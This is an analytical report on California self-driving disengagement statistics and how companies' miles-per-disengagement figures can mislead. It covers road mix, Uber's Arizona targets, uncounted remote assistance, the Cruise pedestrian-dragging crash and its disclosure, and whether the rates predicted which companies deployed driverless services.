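That is one every 4,170 miles or so. Now the company moves most of its testing downtown, so that 80 percent of the miles are in cities. The combined figure drops to about 1,230 miles, although the car hasn't changed at all. (It is the rates that have to be averaged. Averaging the distances would give 16,200 miles for the first mix, which is far too high.)

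The shift can hide real progress. If the company had doubled the car's performance on both kinds of road during the same year, its published figure would still have fallen by about 40 percent. Differences in road mix can also reverse a ranking between companies. A rival whose car is half as good on both kinds of road, but which does 90 percent of its driving on highways, would report about 3,450 miles per disengagement and look almost three times better.

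*Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) describes a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on the University of California San Diego campus in the summer and autumn of 2019. One safety driver made every takeover. The vehicle averaged 414 metres between takeovers in summer and 283 in autumn, when students were moving in and the routes were busier. The paper's figures imply about 175 takeovers in summer and 61 in autumn. With those counts, chance alone would produce such a large difference in average distance only about once in a hundred times.

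Crowds are the most likely explanation, but the software also went through several releases, and the two mail routes had very different shares of alleys and footpaths. The drop was larger when measured by distance (32 percent) than by time (26 percent), because the vehicle moved more slowly in autumn.

Paz and colleagues proposed separate figures for each type of road, from freeways to alleys without marked lanes. A reader could then weight each company's figures by the same mix of roads and compare the results. California's filings didn't allow this because they omitted where the miles were driven, so nobody outside a company could calculate a rate for San Francisco alone.

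### Waymo's worse rate in 2021

At its 2020 rate, Waymo would have had about 77 disengagements in the 2.3 million miles it drove in 2021. It had 292, so chance does not explain the rise.

That year, Waymo introduced the fifth generation of its driving system on a new vehicle, the electric Jaguar I-PACE, and moved its testing into San Francisco. Waymo (2022) reported more than 2.7 million miles of automated driving in the city in 2021, in conditions that included fog, dense traffic and a street full of pedestrians on a Saturday night. Its state filing lists only 2.3 million miles for all of California, perhaps because the filing ended in November. Nearly all of Waymo's Californian testing must therefore have taken place in San Francisco.

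The company blamed the new vehicle, according to the Verge article copied at TechYes. Jeffs blamed the city, which he called "a crucible of fire" compared with the places where Waymo had tested before. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Templeton pointed out that because the vehicle and the city changed at the same time, nobody could measure how much harder San Francisco was than Silicon Valley. Waymo would have had to run some old vehicles in San Francisco or some new ones in Silicon Valley, and publish their rates separately, to make that comparison possible.

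The change in roads alone could explain the drop in Waymo's figure. Its rate worsened by a factor of 3.8, and in the invented example above, moving an unchanged car from highways to cities worsened its rate by a factor of 3.4. But Cruise also tested in San Francisco and reported one disengagement every 41,700 miles in 2021. This suggests that testing there does not always lead to few miles per disengagement, although Cruise had years of practice in the city and its own rule for what to report.

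Driving conditions vary even within San Francisco. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of a self-driving service whose early test areas in the city had fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, its cars spent more time in dense districts, and human drivers on the same streets would be expected to crash at a rate over 30 percent above the county average.

Waymo's worse rate therefore shows only that a new system on harder streets had a higher rate of reported disengagements than an old system on easier ones. It does not show whether the technology had got worse, though Waymo did start carrying members of the public in San Francisco that same year, with safety drivers.

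### From a failure rate to the chance of finishing a trip

A passenger may care more about the chance of completing a trip without a failure than about the average distance between failures. Under the constant-rate assumption, the average distance determines that chance for a trip of a given length.

Let m be the mean time between failures, and divide a trip of length t into n short pieces. The chance of a failure in each piece is about t/(nm), so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − t/(nm))^n. As the pieces get shorter, this approaches:

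probability of success = exp(−t/m)

On a trip as long as the mean time between failures, the probability of having no failure is exp(−1), or 37 percent, which is lower than the 50 percent many people would guess. For a trip of length t and a mean time between failures of m, the probability is 50 percent when exp(−t/m) = 0.5, which gives t = m × ln 2, or 0.69m. For a 99 percent chance, t is only 0.01m. The formula also works for distance. With one disengagement every 17,060 miles, Waymo's 2022 cars had a 50 percent chance of going 11,800 miles without one and a 99 percent chance of going about 170 miles without one.

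If the failure rate is constant, the distance a system can drive with a 99 percent chance of no failure is about 1/69 of the distance it can drive with a 50 percent chance. A system can therefore look impressive at 50 percent reliability and still be unfit for work that demands 99 percent.

When the failure rate varies from trip to trip, the 50 percent figure becomes unreliable. For example, half of all miles might be on easy roads with a failure every 1,000 miles and half on hard roads with a failure every 10, with each trip staying on one kind of road. The overall average is then a failure every 19.8 miles, so the formula gives an even chance of completing 13.7 miles. The correct distance is about 34 miles, because trips on the easy roads hardly ever fail. For a 99 percent chance, both methods give about 0.2 miles.

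### METR's estimate for Tesla

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure from software tasks to other fields, including driving with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving."

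The driving data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys of owners with records from two tracking apps. METR treated an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. It dropped software versions with few city or highway miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight, which removes the largest effect of a changing mix of roads. It converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied the mean time between disengagements by ln 2.

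Suppose a version of the software averages 100 miles between disengagements in cities and 400 on highways. If it drives the same number of miles on each, the combined average is 160 miles. Driving 80 of those miles at 30 miles per hour and 80 at 60 takes four hours, so the 50 percent horizon is about 2.8 hours and the 99 percent horizon is about two and a half minutes.

METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, much more slowly than the horizons it estimated for software and mathematics. If that pace continued, going from completing a given drive half the time to completing it 99 percent of the time would take about ten years, because it requires a 69-fold improvement, or just over six doublings.

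METR noted that Tesla owners may turn the system on only where they know it works, which would lengthen the estimated horizon. METR was more concerned that the estimate does not describe the best self-driving cars, because Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo does not publish the data needed to include it, and METR was unsure how to interpret the company's claims, dating back to 2017, of thousands of miles between interventions.

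Thousands of owners, each with their own tolerance for risk, decide when to take over, so no common rule determines what gets counted. If owners learned over the years to trust the system, or began to use it on harder roads, the trend would change without any change in the software. METR also draws its trend lines only through systems that beat every earlier one, and a version with a lucky run of data is more likely to set a record. Leaving out versions with few miles reduces that effect but does not remove it.

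For most other fields, METR fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths instead of assuming a constant failure rate. The philosopher Toby Ord has noted that if a task consists of many steps that must all succeed, the exponential formula should apply instead. The choice of formula makes little difference to the 50 percent horizon, but it matters at high reliability. With the average slope that METR found on its own software tasks, the logistic curve makes the 99 percent horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50 percent one, while the exponential formula makes it 69 times shorter.

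## Finding how a number could improve without a better car

A company can raise its miles per disengagement by picking easier roads, encouraging safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, or doing its difficult testing where nobody has to report it. It can also publicise its best drives, or have staff help the car in ways that no form records. For each of these, an auditor should ask whether the company did it to improve the number, made a permitted choice that happened to improve it, or merely had the opportunity. Most accusations about disengagement reports show only that the company had the opportunity, though a few rest on an admission or sworn testimony.

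### Where the cars drove

In the best-known version of this concern, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told The Verge that if he wanted to look better, he would do "a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and his real testing elsewhere, according to Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, wrote on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that a company could collect a lot of miles by circling an empty block at four in the morning in perfect weather, but that these would be nothing like crossing all 446 of Pittsburgh's bridges in a blizzard. Neither man named a company that had done this, and Koopman said he was not accusing anyone of doing it on purpose.

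Companies chose where to test, and their choices changed what the filings covered. Bigelow (2018) reported in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* that Waymo's Californian mileage fell by 55 percent in 2017 as it moved testing to Phoenix and elsewhere. Waymo drove nearly two million miles nationwide that year, so its published rate of one disengagement every 5,596 miles covered less than a fifth of its driving. The move was legal, and it may not have made Waymo's record look better. Templeton guessed in 2019 that Waymo's cars performed better around Phoenix than their Californian figures suggested.

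Bosch's choice of what to test made it look worse. It had 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles in 2017, and a spokesperson told Bigelow that Bosch used its three cars in California to test unusual and difficult situations for products that were not close to release.

Self-driving truck companies have the most freedom to choose where to use their systems. Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck start-up, noted in a HackerNoon article that the drive from Houston to Phoenix is more than 1,100 miles, nearly all of it on one interstate highway. The company wrote that it could have switched its system on only where it worked best and truthfully claimed very long runs without a disengagement.

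California's form did not show where the miles were driven, so the only evidence of easy miles is each car's monthly mileage. A car averaging 60 miles per hour on a highway covers 1,000 miles in about 17 hours, while a car averaging 25 in a city needs 40 hours. If miles per car jump in the same months that the disengagement rate falls, the company may have moved to faster roads, although longer shifts would also raise the mileage.

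### What companies told safety drivers

A safety driver who waits longer before taking over will record fewer disengagements, because some situations will resolve themselves. Koopman argued that companies which told their drivers to be extra cautious therefore looked worse, and that competition would push managers to let borderline cases go. He imagined a test car running a red light late at night. The driver sees the junction is empty and, knowing the company wants good numbers, lets the car go through. Nobody is hurt, and the company records no disengagement. Templeton made a similar argument in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*. He thought the state should measure how safe the testing was, and that measuring the quality of the prototypes instead was pushing companies towards unsafe practices.

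Something close to Koopman's example happened at Starsky. Early on, a large status board displayed the company's miles per disengagement, and management made clear that the number mattered to investors. The number improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode in the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had stopped disengaging as long as the truck did not threaten other traffic, and thought this was helping the company. By the company's account, displaying the number was enough to cause this, without any manager ordering the driver to hold back. The story comes from Starsky itself, which makes it more credible than an accusation from a rival.

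In The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019), Robbie Miller, a former operations manager at Uber, said that the metric encouraged drivers not to disengage in unsafe situations, and that companies used "absurd definitions" to erase thousands of safety-related disengagements. Miller had seen one programme from the inside, but by then he worked for a company selling a different kind of driving technology, and his quoted remarks did not name the companies he meant.

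To detect this kind of pressure, an auditor needs a second measure of how well the car drives, such as hard braking, traffic violations or lane keeping. If takeovers become rarer while those measures stay the same, the drivers have probably changed more than the car. Outsiders seldom see such data, but California required companies to report every collision.

### More crashes than disengagements

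Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements in both September and October 2017. Its other figures suggested rapid progress. According to Bigelow, its miles per disengagement rose from 395 in the first three months of the reporting year to 5,224 in the last three. Cruise had 12 disengagements in those last three months, including four in November, so it had eight in September and October combined. Since crashes outnumbered disengagements in each of those two months, it must have had at least ten crashes across them. Over the whole year, Cruise drove 26 percent of the state's automated miles and had 21 of the 27 crashes.

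Safety drivers often take over as a precaution, so takeovers should greatly outnumber crashes. If they don't, the drivers may be reacting too late or the company may be leaving takeovers out of its report.

Another, innocent explanation is that no takeover could have prevented the crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind, and a safety driver waiting at a red light can do little to prevent that.

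Cruise attributed the crashes at least partly to where it tested. More than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles were in San Francisco, where traffic is complex. That could explain why it had so many crashes, but difficult traffic should also have led to many takeovers. Cruise's narrow rule for what to report better explains why it reported so few. Nothing in the filings shows that its drivers held back from taking over.

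### Uber's targets in Arizona

Uber's testing in Arizona is the best-documented case of a company managing its programme by miles per intervention, where "intervention" was Uber's term for a disengagement. Arizona did not require companies to publish anything, so the figures come from leaked documents and emails.

| Date | What Uber or its staff counted | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2017 | All interventions | 0.9 |
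| Week ending 8 March 2017 | All interventions | 0.8 |
| Week of 5 March 2017, Scottsdale Road | All interventions | 0.67 |
| Same week, Scottsdale Road | "Bad experiences" such as harsh braking | 2 |
| Same week, university loop | All interventions | 1.3 |
| Same week, university loop | "Bad experiences" | 7 |
| Same week, university loop | Critical interventions | none in 449 miles |
| March 2018 | Target for all interventions | 13 |
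| March 2018, Miller's email | Takeovers by safety drivers | 1 to 3 |

*Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) provides the first two rows, and *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* (Anand) provides the figures for the two routes. Uber told Anand that its count could include a car handing back control near the end of a trip. An intervention was critical if the system gave up control or the driver prevented a likely collision.

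A year later, Uber was "struggling to meet its target of 13 miles," according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). Boing Boing (2018) mistook this target for the actual average, reporting that Uber's cars needed help every 13 miles. Miller's email to Uber executives on 13 March 2018 suggests that drivers were taking over every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary.

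News stories compared Uber's 13 miles per intervention in Arizona with Waymo's 5,600 in California. Uber was probably far behind, but its figure covered all interventions, while Waymo reported only those it judged necessary for safety. Lee (2018) pointed out that the public didn't know how Waymo or Cruise performed in Arizona, because they did not have to disclose it.

Miller also wrote that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. According to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, Uber's fleet had driven more than three million test miles by the time of the crash. Over that distance, the NTSB's 37 crashes and incidents average about one every 80,000 miles. Miller may have counted minor scrapes that never entered Uber's records, or may have been describing a period that was worse than average.

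In the months before the crash, Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure to show progress. The company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing it. He planned to visit Phoenix in April 2018, and staff there wanted to give him a ride without interventions. Uber tripled its total test mileage between September 2017 and March 2018. In autumn 2017 it went from two people in each car to one. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's job, recording events, simple enough for the driver. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a layer of protection and gave the remaining operator more to do.

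Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and reviewed internal emails, reported that an Uber planning document in November 2017 set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a large demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because a sudden manoeuvre could cause a crash if the safety driver and other motorists did not react in time. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. An employee pointed out to Business Insider that gentler responses could also make the ride smoother. Turning off hard braking would have reduced bad experiences even if the car perceived the road no better than before, but the timing alone does not prove that this was the motive.

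On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, as designed, suppressed braking for one second to give the operator time to act. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

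That movement ended automated mode, so a miles-per-intervention metric would count the crash as one intervention after 19 minutes of uninterrupted automated driving.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. None of its findings mentions the 13-mile target. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* says that Uber graded operators' bonuses on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and that this operator had earned one for the last quarter of 2017. Other employees told Business Insider that bonuses elsewhere in the unit rewarded reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said only a few people had received them. Uber later acknowledged that some of its progress measures had created "perverse incentives," but there is no evidence that these incentives stopped this operator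 from braking.

The NTSB also cited research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in a system that rarely fails. As a car improves, its safety driver may pay less attention and miss moments when they should take over, which would make the disengagement rate improve more than the car does. Cameras pointed at the driver can reveal this inattention. Uber had installed them, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

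### Which tests fell outside the report

California's filings covered only some kinds of testing, so a company could keep a poor result out of the public record by choosing where to test or how to classify its system.

Uber moved some of its cars to Arizona after California stopped its San Francisco trial in December 2016 for lack of a permit. A company document gave "favorable regulatory environment, favorable weather conditions" as reasons for choosing the Phoenix area, according to the caption of Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. The document does not show that Uber wanted to hide its intervention rate. NTSB investigators learned that Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, so state officials could not have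 judged that rate.

Testing elsewhere can also make a company look worse than it is. Fenwick quoted the transport reporter Jack Stewart's example of a company that might try out new, faulty software near its Californian headquarters while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona. Only the faulty software would appear in the filings.

Tesla stayed out of the filings mainly because its software was classified as Level 2 driver assistance. It reported 550 automated miles and 182 disengagements in California for 2016, or one every three miles. It reported no testing for 2017, and Crowe reported its statement for 2018 that it "did not test any vehicles on public roads in California in autonomous mode." Its customers were using the Level 2 software throughout. In early 2026, Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area still relied on drivers supervising "Full Self-Driving," according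 to Sherwood News. Takeovers in such cars would not have counted under the old rule.

Unreported testing shows up as a mismatch between a company's filing and its other statements. If a company announces millions of miles nationwide but reports a few hundred thousand, or advertises self-driving but reports no miles, its disengagement rate covers little or none of its driving.

### Which demonstrations companies chose

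A company controls almost everything about a demonstration. It can choose an easy route, rehearse it, repeat the drive until one attempt succeeds and show only that attempt.

In October 2016 a self-driving truck from Otto, which Uber had bought, delivered beer across 120 miles of Colorado highway with the driver in the sleeping compartment. According to the state's planning document, which Anand obtained, Otto had practised on that route for a month, 16 hours a day, with safety drivers at the wheel. Otto went ahead with the delivery after five consecutive runs without an intervention, and state troopers surrounded the truck during the trip.

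Five successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability. A truck with only a 55 percent chance of completing the route would still complete it five times in a row about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Steven Shladover, who chaired a national research committee on vehicle automation, told Anand that nobody could tell from the rehearsals whether the system was safe, because crashes happen when another driver does something stupid, and a few hundred hours are too few to encounter such cases. Otto's preparation was sensible for a risky stunt, and the authorities knew about it. But viewers of the company's video could easily have mistaken one prepared trip for a general ability.

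Tesla published a video that same month of a car driving itself from a house to the company's offices. It opened with text stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that the car had followed a route mapped in advance with technology that customers' cars did not have. He also said that drivers had taken over during practice runs and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. According to Elluswamy, Tesla intended the video to show what it could build rather than what customers could already buy.

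Tesla's filing for 2016 would have given viewers a better idea of the car's reliability than the video did. At one disengagement every three miles, a car has about a 4 percent chance of driving ten miles without one, so a company would need around 27 attempts on average to film such a drive. Elluswamy's testimony shows that the video misrepresented the technology, but not that Tesla falsified the filing.

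Companies can also blame a visible failure on a person. On the first day of Uber's San Francisco trial in December 2016, one of its cars ran a red light, and Uber blamed human error. Two months later, the New York Times reported that the car had been driving itself (recounted in Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). If a company can wrongly blame a person for a failure that bystanders saw, an auditor should ask for the car's own data before accepting the company's explanation of a failure that no outsider saw.

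For any demonstration, the auditor should ask how many attempts the company made, who picked the route, and whether the car had driven it before. If the company publishes only the successful attempt, readers can't calculate a success rate.

### What human help went uncounted

A driverless car sometimes meets a scene that its software cannot resolve, such as a lane half-closed by cones. It slows or stops and sends camera images to a remote worker, who might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a path around the cones before the car continues. The software drives the whole time, so automated mode never ends and there is no disengagement to report. If the worker steered the car directly, automated mode would end, and California's form did have an entry for disengagements by a remote operator.

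A self-driving car's failure can go unreported if the car stops and asks for remote help instead of leaving automated mode. An engineer told Business Insider that Uber's software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects, and that the car would then stop, call for remote assistance or drop out of automated mode. Only dropping out of automated mode would have counted as a disengagement, although the mistake was the same in each case. Uber denied that its cars stopped for shadows and said they stopped for real branches.

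Cruise gave the most detailed figures. In November 2023, weeks after a crash led California to suspend the company's permits, Kyle Vogt wrote on the forum Hacker News that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4 percent of the time on average. Cruise also told CNBC that a car started a remote session every four to five miles. Its last full-year filing before that, for 2022, reported one disengagement every 95,901 miles. Its cars therefore started remote sessions roughly 20,000 times as often as its test cars had a reported disengagement.

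That ratio exaggerates how much the cars depended on people. Vogt said that the cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and that many of the problems cleared up before anyone looked. The two figures also come from different years, and one covers driverless cars while the other covers cars with safety drivers. But the comparison shows that 95,901 miles was not the distance a Cruise car could travel without human help. Cruise broke no rule by leaving these sessions out, because the form did not require them.

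Waymo has said that its remote staff answer the car's questions and do not drive it. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of these workers were in the Philippines. In *Uber License to Kill* (2026), a pamphlet against a ballot measure sponsored by Uber, Consumer Watchdog complained that such workers were outside any regulatory framework and reported that Senator Ed Markey had called them "backseat drivers."

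The same pamphlet put the developer Nuro's figure at under 700 miles per disengagement and concluded that its car could not go that far "without human intervention," while Waymo's could go nearly 20,000 miles. Neither figure includes remote advice, so they cannot show how far either company's cars travel without help. Knowing where the staff work doesn't show this either. An auditor would need the number of requests per mile, how many would have left the car stuck if unanswered, and how often a worker gave wrong advice.

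Tesla opened its ride service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring each ride from the front passenger seat, and Sherwood News reported in early 2026 that the company was gradually removing these monitors. A car with an empty driver's seat can still depend on a monitor inside it. Tesla would have to publish how often the monitors stepped in before these cars could be compared fairly with cars that carry only passengers.

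When a company's figures leave out human help, its staffing and its cars' behaviour may still reveal it. A car waiting for advice stands still for no visible reason, and a fleet that needs a lot of advice needs many remote workers per car. If disengagements fall while the remote workforce grows faster than the fleet, people may be doing some of the work credited to the software.

### The companies' reply

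Developers answered that the metric made ambitious testing look bad. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, made this argument in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, an article on the news site Axios.

He wrote that too few disengagements can mean a car is not meeting situations it could learn from, and that teams should not try to minimise them just because the public will see them. Koopman agreed that disengagements could rise at a company making excellent progress, for example in the week it first let its cars drive in rain.

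Aurora stood to benefit from this argument. According to The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, it reported 10.6 disengagements per thousand miles for 2019, more than a hundred times Waymo's rate, and called such figures "misguided." But Waymo and Cruise, which had the best rates among the large programmes, also objected to the metric that year, so the complaint was not just an excuse for poor results.

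Uber replied in much the same way after the Tempe crash, according to Ridesharing Forum's *Uber Metrics for Autonomous Vehicle Performance*. It told Time magazine that, without context, miles per intervention could be "one of the least useful" of its measures, because the same software could produce very different figures depending on where and how the company tested it. This is true, but Uber had still managed its staff by the measure, with a target of 13 miles per intervention.

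After Starsky discovered why its number had risen, it rethought its metrics and changed how it explained progress to investors, who were the reason it had put the number on the board. It wrote that a company has to take on harder tasks to improve, and that focusing on a good disengagement rate could distract it from doing so. Starsky still saw an internal use for miles per disengagement, which was comparing versions of its software on runs under similar conditions, where its engineers knew the route and could examine each takeover.

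## Testing whether the rates predicted deployment

A metric with vague definitions and uneven conditions can still be useful if the companies that do well on it later succeed. Waymo (2017) cited its latest disengagement report as one indication of progress while it prepared to bring fully self-driving cars to more people. Enough years have passed to compare the disengagement rates with what the companies did next.

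### Deciding what counts as a hit

Anyone checking a metric against later events should set the rules before looking up the outcomes, because nearly any result can be interpreted as a success in hindsight. Here the outcome is deployment in the United States within three years, where deployment means a regular driverless service open to the public.

The rates came with no threshold above which a car was ready, so the test compares pairs of companies in which one has a deployment three years later and the other does not. A pair is a hit if the company with the deployment had more miles per disengagement at the start, and a miss if it had fewer. Guessing would give hits about half the time. Pairs in which both companies or neither deployed can't be used to test whether the rates predicted deployment.

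| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Status at the end of 2021 | Miles per disengagement, 2020 | Status at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 11,017 | Public driverless service in Phoenix | 29,945 | Paid driverless service in Phoenix and San Francisco |
| Cruise | 5,205 | Driverless tests in San Francisco | 28,520 | Driverless permits suspended, no service |
| Zoox | 1,923 | Tests with safety drivers | 1,627 | Driverless tests |
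| AutoX | 191 | Driverless tests in Shenzhen, China | 20,367 | Permit for driverless tests in California |
| Apple | 1.1 | Tests with safety drivers | 145 | Tests with safety drivers |
| Tesla | none reported | Driver assistance only | none reported | Driver assistance only |

The rates come from the lists that Crowe and The Robot Report published. Waymo was the only company in the table with a deployment at the end of either period, and it had the best rate at the start of both. Each period therefore gives four hits and no misses. The test excludes Tesla because it reported no automated miles and so has no rate.

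The result for 2023 depends on the day chosen. On 1 October 2023, Cruise also had a public driverless service in San Francisco, so the test would have given six hits out of six. Cruise had lost its permits by the end of that month.

### The best case for the metric

When the 2018 reports came out, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* called the disengagement "a messy statistic" but judged that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, with Zoox coming up behind. Later events supported this judgment. Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told The Michigan Engineer. Cruise was the next company to test without a driver on a large scale.

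The metric also did well on the longer list of 28 companies in Crowe's article, if the outcome is any driverless operation, including tests. Templeton noted in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that four companies reported driverless miles in California for 2021: Cruise, Nuro, Pony.ai and Baidu, which tests under the name Apollo. Waymo was running driverless cars in Arizona. Those five companies had come first, second, fourth, fifth and seventh in the 2018 rankings. In a random ranking, the chance of all five landing in the top seven would be about 1 in 4,700.

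A metric should also predict deployment better than the simplest alternative, which here is the number of miles each company drove. Ranked by 2018 mileage, the same five companies came first, second, seventh, ninth and tenth. That ranking predicted deployment better than chance, but not as well as the disengagement rate did.

The rates' success in predicting deployment is somewhat less impressive because many companies low on the list were not trying to run a taxi service. These included Honda, BMW, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the navigation company Telenav, some with only a few dozen or a few hundred miles. The rate helped separate serious robotaxi developers from the rest, but the companies' business plans would have done so too.

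The eight hits in the table all involve Waymo, so they are also weaker evidence than eight independent successes would be. One of them, Waymo's lead over Cruise in 2020, was too small to be meaningful. If the two fleets had been equally good, their 48 disengagements would on average have split 21.6 for Waymo and 26.4 for Cruise, given the distances they drove. Waymo actually had 21 and Cruise had 27.

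### Where the rankings failed

From 2021, the best disengagement rates no longer belonged to the company that would succeed. Waymo went from one disengagement every 29,945 miles to one every 7,900 or so in the year it changed both its vehicle and its test city. A reader who treated the rate as a forecast would have concluded in early 2022 that Waymo was years from a driverless service in San Francisco.

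Waymo steadily gained the approvals it needed. According to its filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, it entered the commission's successive programmes in July 2019, February 2022, November 2022 and August 2023. The last one let it charge for driverless rides. In 2023 Waymo averaged 17,311 miles per disengagement, still 42 percent fewer than in 2020.

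Pony.ai is a smaller example of the opposite error. According to techyes' *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*, it had 20 disengagements in 305,616 miles in 2021, or about one every 15,300 miles. That was almost twice Waymo's distance per disengagement. But one of Pony.ai's driverless cars had a disengagement and a minor crash involving no other vehicle, and the company lost its driverless permit.

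The 2023 rankings also failed to predict deployment. Amazon-owned Zoox ranked first among the companies that reported any disengagements, with four in 710,409 miles, or one every 177,602 miles. That was ten times Waymo's distance between disengagements. Chance cannot explain the gap, because even the lower end of Zoox's 95 percent interval is about 69,000 miles. On 2 December 2026, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo led the US in paid driverless rides and in the number of cities served.

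The rates' most serious failure as a predictor was Cruise, which had the best disengagement rate of the large programmes in 2022 but no longer existed three years later. It reported no disengagements for the year to November 2023, during which one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian along a street.

### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman in a crosswalk on Market Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath, reaching nearly 8 miles per hour. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free her. She survived with serious injuries.

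Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the collision. The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. It would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the impact as frontal. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

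Cruise's account to officials did the company as much harm as the crash. Cruise later published the findings of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. By the morning of 3 October, over 100 employees knew about the dragging. That day, Cruise briefed the San Francisco mayor's office, the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Cruise staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole incident and to answer any questions.

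In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Nobody from Cruise told them aloud that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. The video played properly when Cruise showed it to the city's police, fire and transport officials that afternoon, and they noticed the dragging and asked about it.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but left the dragging out of its first written report to the agency. It also did not correct its press statement, in which it blamed the Nissan's driver. Quinn Emanuel attributed this to a fixation on rebutting news stories that the Cruise car had caused the accident.

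On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the second movement. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive anyone, but it criticised the company's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Because the firm was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators, its finding about intent deserves some caution. Its criticism is more credible because it came from Cruise's own lawyers.

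Cruise stopped all its driving nationwide and recalled its software. Its chief executive left, as did nine other people it connected with the response. Smart Cities Dive reported investigations by the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. In January 2024, Cruise offered to settle with the CPUC. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that the company paid the woman roughly $10 million and that California regulators fined it. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

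Cruise failed partly because of its managers, and a count of driving failures could not have detected bad management. If Cruise's staff had described the dragging to the DMV on the first morning, the company might have kept its permits or got them back sooner. But the software's response to the collision was also a grave driving failure.

Disengagements were badly suited to revealing that failure. A safety driver would have braked and kept the car still, so the software's response after the impact would never have been tested. The filing would have shown one disengagement at most. In nearly all of the disengagements Cruise reported for 2022, a person also acted before the software had to handle the aftermath of a collision.

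### Forecasts from the trend

People used the rates to rank companies and also to estimate when the technology would be ready. The usual method is modeled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. A forecaster finds how long Waymo's miles per disengagement took to double, assumes that the doubling continues, and calculates when the figure would reach the human level.

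Suppose someone had tried this in early 2019. Google's miles per disengagement rose from 1,244 in its first report to 11,017 in 2018, doubling just over three times in about 37 months, or once every 12 months. But the first report covered the most primitive cars. From 2016, when Crowe's article gives 5,128 miles, the figure doubled only a little more than once in 24 months, or once every 22 months.

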